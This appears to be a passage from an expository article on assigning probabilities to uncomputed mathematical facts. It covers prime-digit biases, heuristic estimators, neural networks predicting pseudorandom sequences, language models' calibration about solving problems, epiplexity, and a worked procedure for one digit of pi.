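- Both numbers are odd half the time. Independence would give ½ × ½ = ¼, so the estimate doubles.
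- Neither is divisible by 3 a third of the time. Independence would give ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, so the estimate falls by a factor of ¾.
- The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and later factors approach 1.

The factors multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 3,425,308, 802 too high. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derived their formula from the same kind of correction. For the pair 1, 1 up to 10^12, their full expression gives a share of 19.8%, so a seller who used it would be wrong by about a tenth of a cent on the dollar instead of more than five cents.

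### The presumption of independence

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, tried to turn such reasoning into a general method. They start by estimating the average of a product XY as the average of X times the average of Y, unless someone has given a reason to think X and Y are related. They call this the presumption of independence. Their proposed "heuristic estimator" would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments, and return an estimate that further arguments could change.

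This could give a price for a ticket on a single conjecture, which Oesterheld and colleagues do not attempt. Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. The corrected model predicts that an even number of that size is the sum of two primes in at least 10^15 ways. If the primes behaved independently apart from the known corrections, the chance that such a number is not the sum of two primes would be below e^(−10^15), and the chances for all larger numbers would add almost nothing. The ticket would then be worth nearly its full prize. The main doubt is whether the primes behave like the model, and the model gives no probability for that.

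Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Correcting the estimated count of prime pairs only for odd and even numbers doubles it to 5.2 million, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present that argument and leave out the others. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good estimator should have and found that no existing candidate had all of them. Their main open problem was whether any estimator can accept the sound uses of the presumption without also accepting misleading ones.

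The method also depends on there being a findable argument whenever independence fails badly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2019 that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The last digits of primes fit this no-coincidence principle. The count for the pair 1, 1 is more than 600 standard deviations below the count expected under independence, and the corrected model accounts for nearly all of the gap.

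In 2025 Neyman published a version of the principle that is precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits as input and give 3n bits as output, with different inputs always giving different outputs. A circuit is called "surprising" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would send about 1,000 of them to outputs that do too. The chance that it sends none is around e^(−1000). Neyman conjectured that there is a fast program for checking explanations that accepts a short explanation for every surprising circuit, but accepts none for at least 99% of random circuits.

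Refuting this conjecture would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, because if P = NP then every surprising circuit has a short proof that it is surprising. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists. Finding an explanation could take far longer than checking it, and a bounded reasoner might have to assign a probability before finding one.

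## Neural networks as bounded predictors

A trained neural network is a bounded reasoner whose limits are easy to measure. They include its size, the amount of data it trained on and how many earlier entries of a sequence it can read before each prediction. Several groups have tested such networks on sequences that follow a fixed rule but look random.

### Learning a random number generator

Simulations often take their "random" numbers from a linear congruential generator, which is fast but much weaker than a cryptographic one. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder on division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1 gives

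1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then 1 again. The order looks jumbled, but odd and even numbers alternate, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The second-last repeats every four steps and the third-last every eight.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next number. They tested the networks on values of a and c that had not appeared in training, so the networks had to infer the rule from the sequence itself. With m fixed at 2^32, about 4.3 billion, a two-layer network predicted the numbers with 100% accuracy once it had been given enough of the sequence. The amount needed grew only as about the fourth root of m. Training took 22 hours on four graphics processors.

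For m = 2048, even a network with a single layer succeeds, and Tao and colleagues worked out how. The network uses the number 2^k steps before the next one, where 2^k is the largest power of two that the sequence so far allows. These two numbers have the same last k binary digits, so the network can copy them. In the short example above, the ninth number is 9, or 1001 in binary, and the number eight steps earlier is 1, or 0001, which has the same last three digits. The network's accuracy therefore jumps each time its position in the sequence reaches a new power of two.

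Networks that also had to infer m needed at least three layers. During training, they first learned to copy sequences with short cycles and later, quite suddenly, learned to predict those with longer cycles. A seller who tested the same network before and after that change would reach opposite conclusions about whether the sequence was predictable.

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used software library, is harder to predict. It is one of the permuted congruential generators, which keep the congruential sequence hidden and output a scrambled part of each number. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks on small members of this family, with m between 2^14 and 2^22. Their largest experiments used about 5.4 billion training numbers and a network with 52 million parameters, the values adjusted during training.

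With m = 2^16 and outputs between 0 and 255, a network trained on one type of generator was almost always right after 128 numbers. A network trained on several types at once also had to identify the type, and was right more than 90% of the time after 512 numbers. In another test, the generator output only the top binary digit of each hidden number. The network still predicted the 256th digit with 95% accuracy, though it did worse at the 64th. A customer who used its predictions to choose between two 50-cent tickets, one on each value of the digit, would make about 45 cents per ticket on average at the 256th digit.

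Networks took longer to learn larger generators. With m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch for 75,000 steps predicted the 640th number correctly only 4% of the time. Tao and Barkeshli got above 90% accuracy up to m = 2^22 by starting networks from the parameters of one trained on a smaller generator.

The number of outputs a network had to read was about half the square root of m, or 1,024 for m = 2^22. For NumPy's generator, which has m = 2^128, the same formula gives about 9 × 10^18. Yet a conventional attack from 2020 can recover the hidden state of a generator of this size from 64 outputs. The attacker must know the multiplier a and may need up to 20,000 hours of processor time. Tao and Barkeshli did not test cryptographic generators.

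Strictly, none of these sequences is time-bounded stochastic, because each one repeats and a selection rule can contain the whole cycle. This is true before and after training, and however much of the sequence a customer has read, although a seller loses money only to a customer who has a trained network. So in practice, a sequence is unpredictable only relative to a specific predictor with a stated size, training and context length.

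### One network and four sequences

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tested a single 300-million-parameter network on four computable binary sequences without retraining it for any of them. The network had been trained only on the output of randomly generated artificial systems. If it gives probability q to the value that occurs, its loss for that entry is log₂(1/q) bits, so a predictor that always gives 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit per entry.

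| Sequence | What determines entry n | Bits per entry after a million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro | whether "11" occurs an even number of times in n written in binary | 0.04 |
| Kolakoski | the sequence lists the lengths of its own runs | 0.13 |
| Primes | whether n is prime | 0.28 |
| Pi | the nth binary digit of pi | 1.00 |

A predictor that knows only how primes thin out has an average log loss of 0.37 bits per entry at that point in the list. If a seller priced bets using only that knowledge, a gambler who bet according to the network's probabilities would gain about 0.09 bits per entry, which over 1,000 entries would multiply the gambler's capital by about 2^90, or 10^27. The network still predicts primes poorly. Its loss is about 0.28 bits per entry, compared with about 0.30 for a predictor that also rules out even numbers and about 0.25 for one that rules out multiples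 of 3 as well.

For pi, the network's loss stayed at one bit however many digits it was given. A short program can compute every digit, but the network would have to find the rule from the digits alone. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that other predictors will fail, especially since it does not fully use divisibility by 2 and 3. Its success on the other three sequences is stronger evidence, because it shows that a successful predictor exists and that even odds would be the wrong probability.

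### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Language models can also state probabilities in words. Several recent studies ask a model for the chance that it will solve a problem, or that an answer it has just given is right.

In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved spaces using differential equations. It chose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues then had it attempt them all (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded eight that were already solved and five with faulty wording. The model settled nine of the other 87, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean.

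| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Someone who bought a $1 ticket on every problem at the model's own prices would have paid about $54 and collected $9. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and result weighted by the number of problems in each row, was 51 percentage points. The model's average Brier penalty was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time or the 0.093 for saying 10% every time.

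The forecasts were more useful for choosing which problems to attempt. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, but only five of the other 70.

Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the list. Even if a forecaster's errors cancel out over all conjectures, its forecasts will be too high for the ones it picks for their high forecasts, because it overrates many of them. The forecasts also give the chance of settling a conjecture, which is different from the chance that it is true. A proof and a counterexample both count as success, so a model could give a 90% chance of settling a conjecture and only a 50% chance that it is true.

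In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) distinguish a forecast made before working on a problem from one made afterwards. During training, their model attempts each problem several times. If six of eight attempts succeed, the right forecast beforehand is 75% for all eight. Afterwards, the ideal forecast is 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. The 75% is a frequency in a reference sequence consisting of the model's own attempts at one problem. On a set of mathematical problems, training a 7-billion-parameter model to give both forecasts cut its calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that used only one.

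*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were better calibrated after answering a question than before. Most gains were modest, and the largest were on mathematical tasks. But longer reasoning can worsen calibration on hard questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. Between the shortest and longest reasoning settings, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by two for Anthropic's Claude.

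Calibrated forecasts can also contradict each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error did not change how often this happened. Suppose a correct answer to one question guarantees a correct answer to another, but a model prices a ticket on the first at 60 cents and a ticket on the second at 50 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if the answer is correct. A customer can sell the first ticket, buy the second and be sure of keeping at least 10 cents.

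*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving a Python problem in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". This gives a model a reason to report a low probability regardless of its actual estimate, whereas under the Brier score, reporting the actual estimate minimizes the expected penalty.

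### Information for a limited observer

The costs in bits in the four-sequence experiment belong to one particular network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* instead considers every program that can run within a time limit T. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible values of some random data X, and the best one, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data. The length of P* is called the **epiplexity** of the data, and the other term is its **time-bounded entropy**. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to it.

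Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a random 1,000-bit seed into a million bits. The output's entropy is 1,000 bits by the usual measure, which ignores computing time. For a polynomial-time observer, the entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant, because the best program treats the output as coin tosses.

Nobody can search through all programs, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* estimates these quantities by training neural networks. One method adds up, over every symbol seen in training, how far the network's loss is above its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 1 bit per symbol to 0.6 over the first billion symbols and then stayed there, the estimated epiplexity would be ½ × 0.4 × 1 billion, or 200 million bits. A more rigorous method usually gives lower figures, but the two methods rank datasets by structure in a fairly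 similar order.

Like computational indistinguishability, these measures apply to a source of data, while stochasticity applies to a single sequence. For a single fixed string, the split between structure and randomness can be almost arbitrary. If the time limit is too short to compute a string of a million bits, a program can either store the whole string or model it as coin tosses. Both descriptions take about a million bits, but nearly all of those bits are classed as structure in the first and as randomness in the second.

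Like Wilber's guessing test, these averages can miss a bias at the square positions. Even if every entry there were a one and all the others were coin tosses, the entropy of the first million entries would fall by just 0.1%. But epiplexity gives figures for finite data and counts the length of the predictor, whereas stochasticity lets a rule include any finite table without counting its length.

### A procedure for one uncomputed fact

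A system that has to put a price on one uncomputed fact could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Estimate the cost of computing the fact. If the cost is less than the likely gain, compute it.
2. Choose a reference sequence of similar facts, some of them already known, without using their values to make the choice.
3. Find the frequency of true statements among the known entries.
4. Search for rules that shift this frequency, with as much computing time as the strongest likely opponent has. Look for rules in one part of the known entries and test them on another.
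5. If a rule shifts the frequency and also picks the fact in question, keep only the entries it picks and return to step 3.
6. When the search finds nothing more, report the frequency and the limits of the search. Withhold it if it has not settled, if too few known entries remain, or if the fact depends on the forecast.

Step 4 has to allow for chance deviations. Suppose the system tests 1,000 rules, each of which picks 100,000 decimal digits. Even if the digits behave like fair draws, two or three rules will probably pick digits whose share of sevens is more than three standard deviations from 10%. If the system ignores any share between 9.58% and 10.42%, the chance of a false alarm across all 1,000 rules is only about 1%.

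We apply the procedure to a ticket on whether the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. No known method can compute that digit in a feasible time, so the system uses the list of all decimal digits of pi. Sevens make up 9.99998% of the first trillion digits.

Peter Trueb's counts of three-digit blocks already test 100 rules of the form "pick the digit after 38". Each rule picks about 225 billion of the 22.4 trillion digits, so a bias of only 0.001 percentage points would be about 16 standard deviations. The counts show no bias that large. The system should also test the digits at square positions, because 10^100 is a square. Trueb's digits include about 4.7 million of these, enough to reveal a bias of around 0.06 percentage points. Only 14 are at positions that are powers of ten, too few for a useful test. If the squares show no bias either, the system reports a probability of 10% and notes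 that it could not test the powers of ten.

No theorem supports extrapolating from the digits already computed to the 10^100th. *Digits of pi* (2025) notes that mathematicians have proved little about the infinite sequence of digits except that it never becomes periodic. The system's prediction depends on the assumptions that the frequency persists far beyond the known digits and that no feasible rule it has not tried would change that frequency. The learning theorems for logical inductors do not justify these assumptions, since they guarantee nothing about the probability assigned to any one digit.

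The same step can fail even for lists that people have checked extensively, as the late reversal in the last digits of consecutive primes showed.
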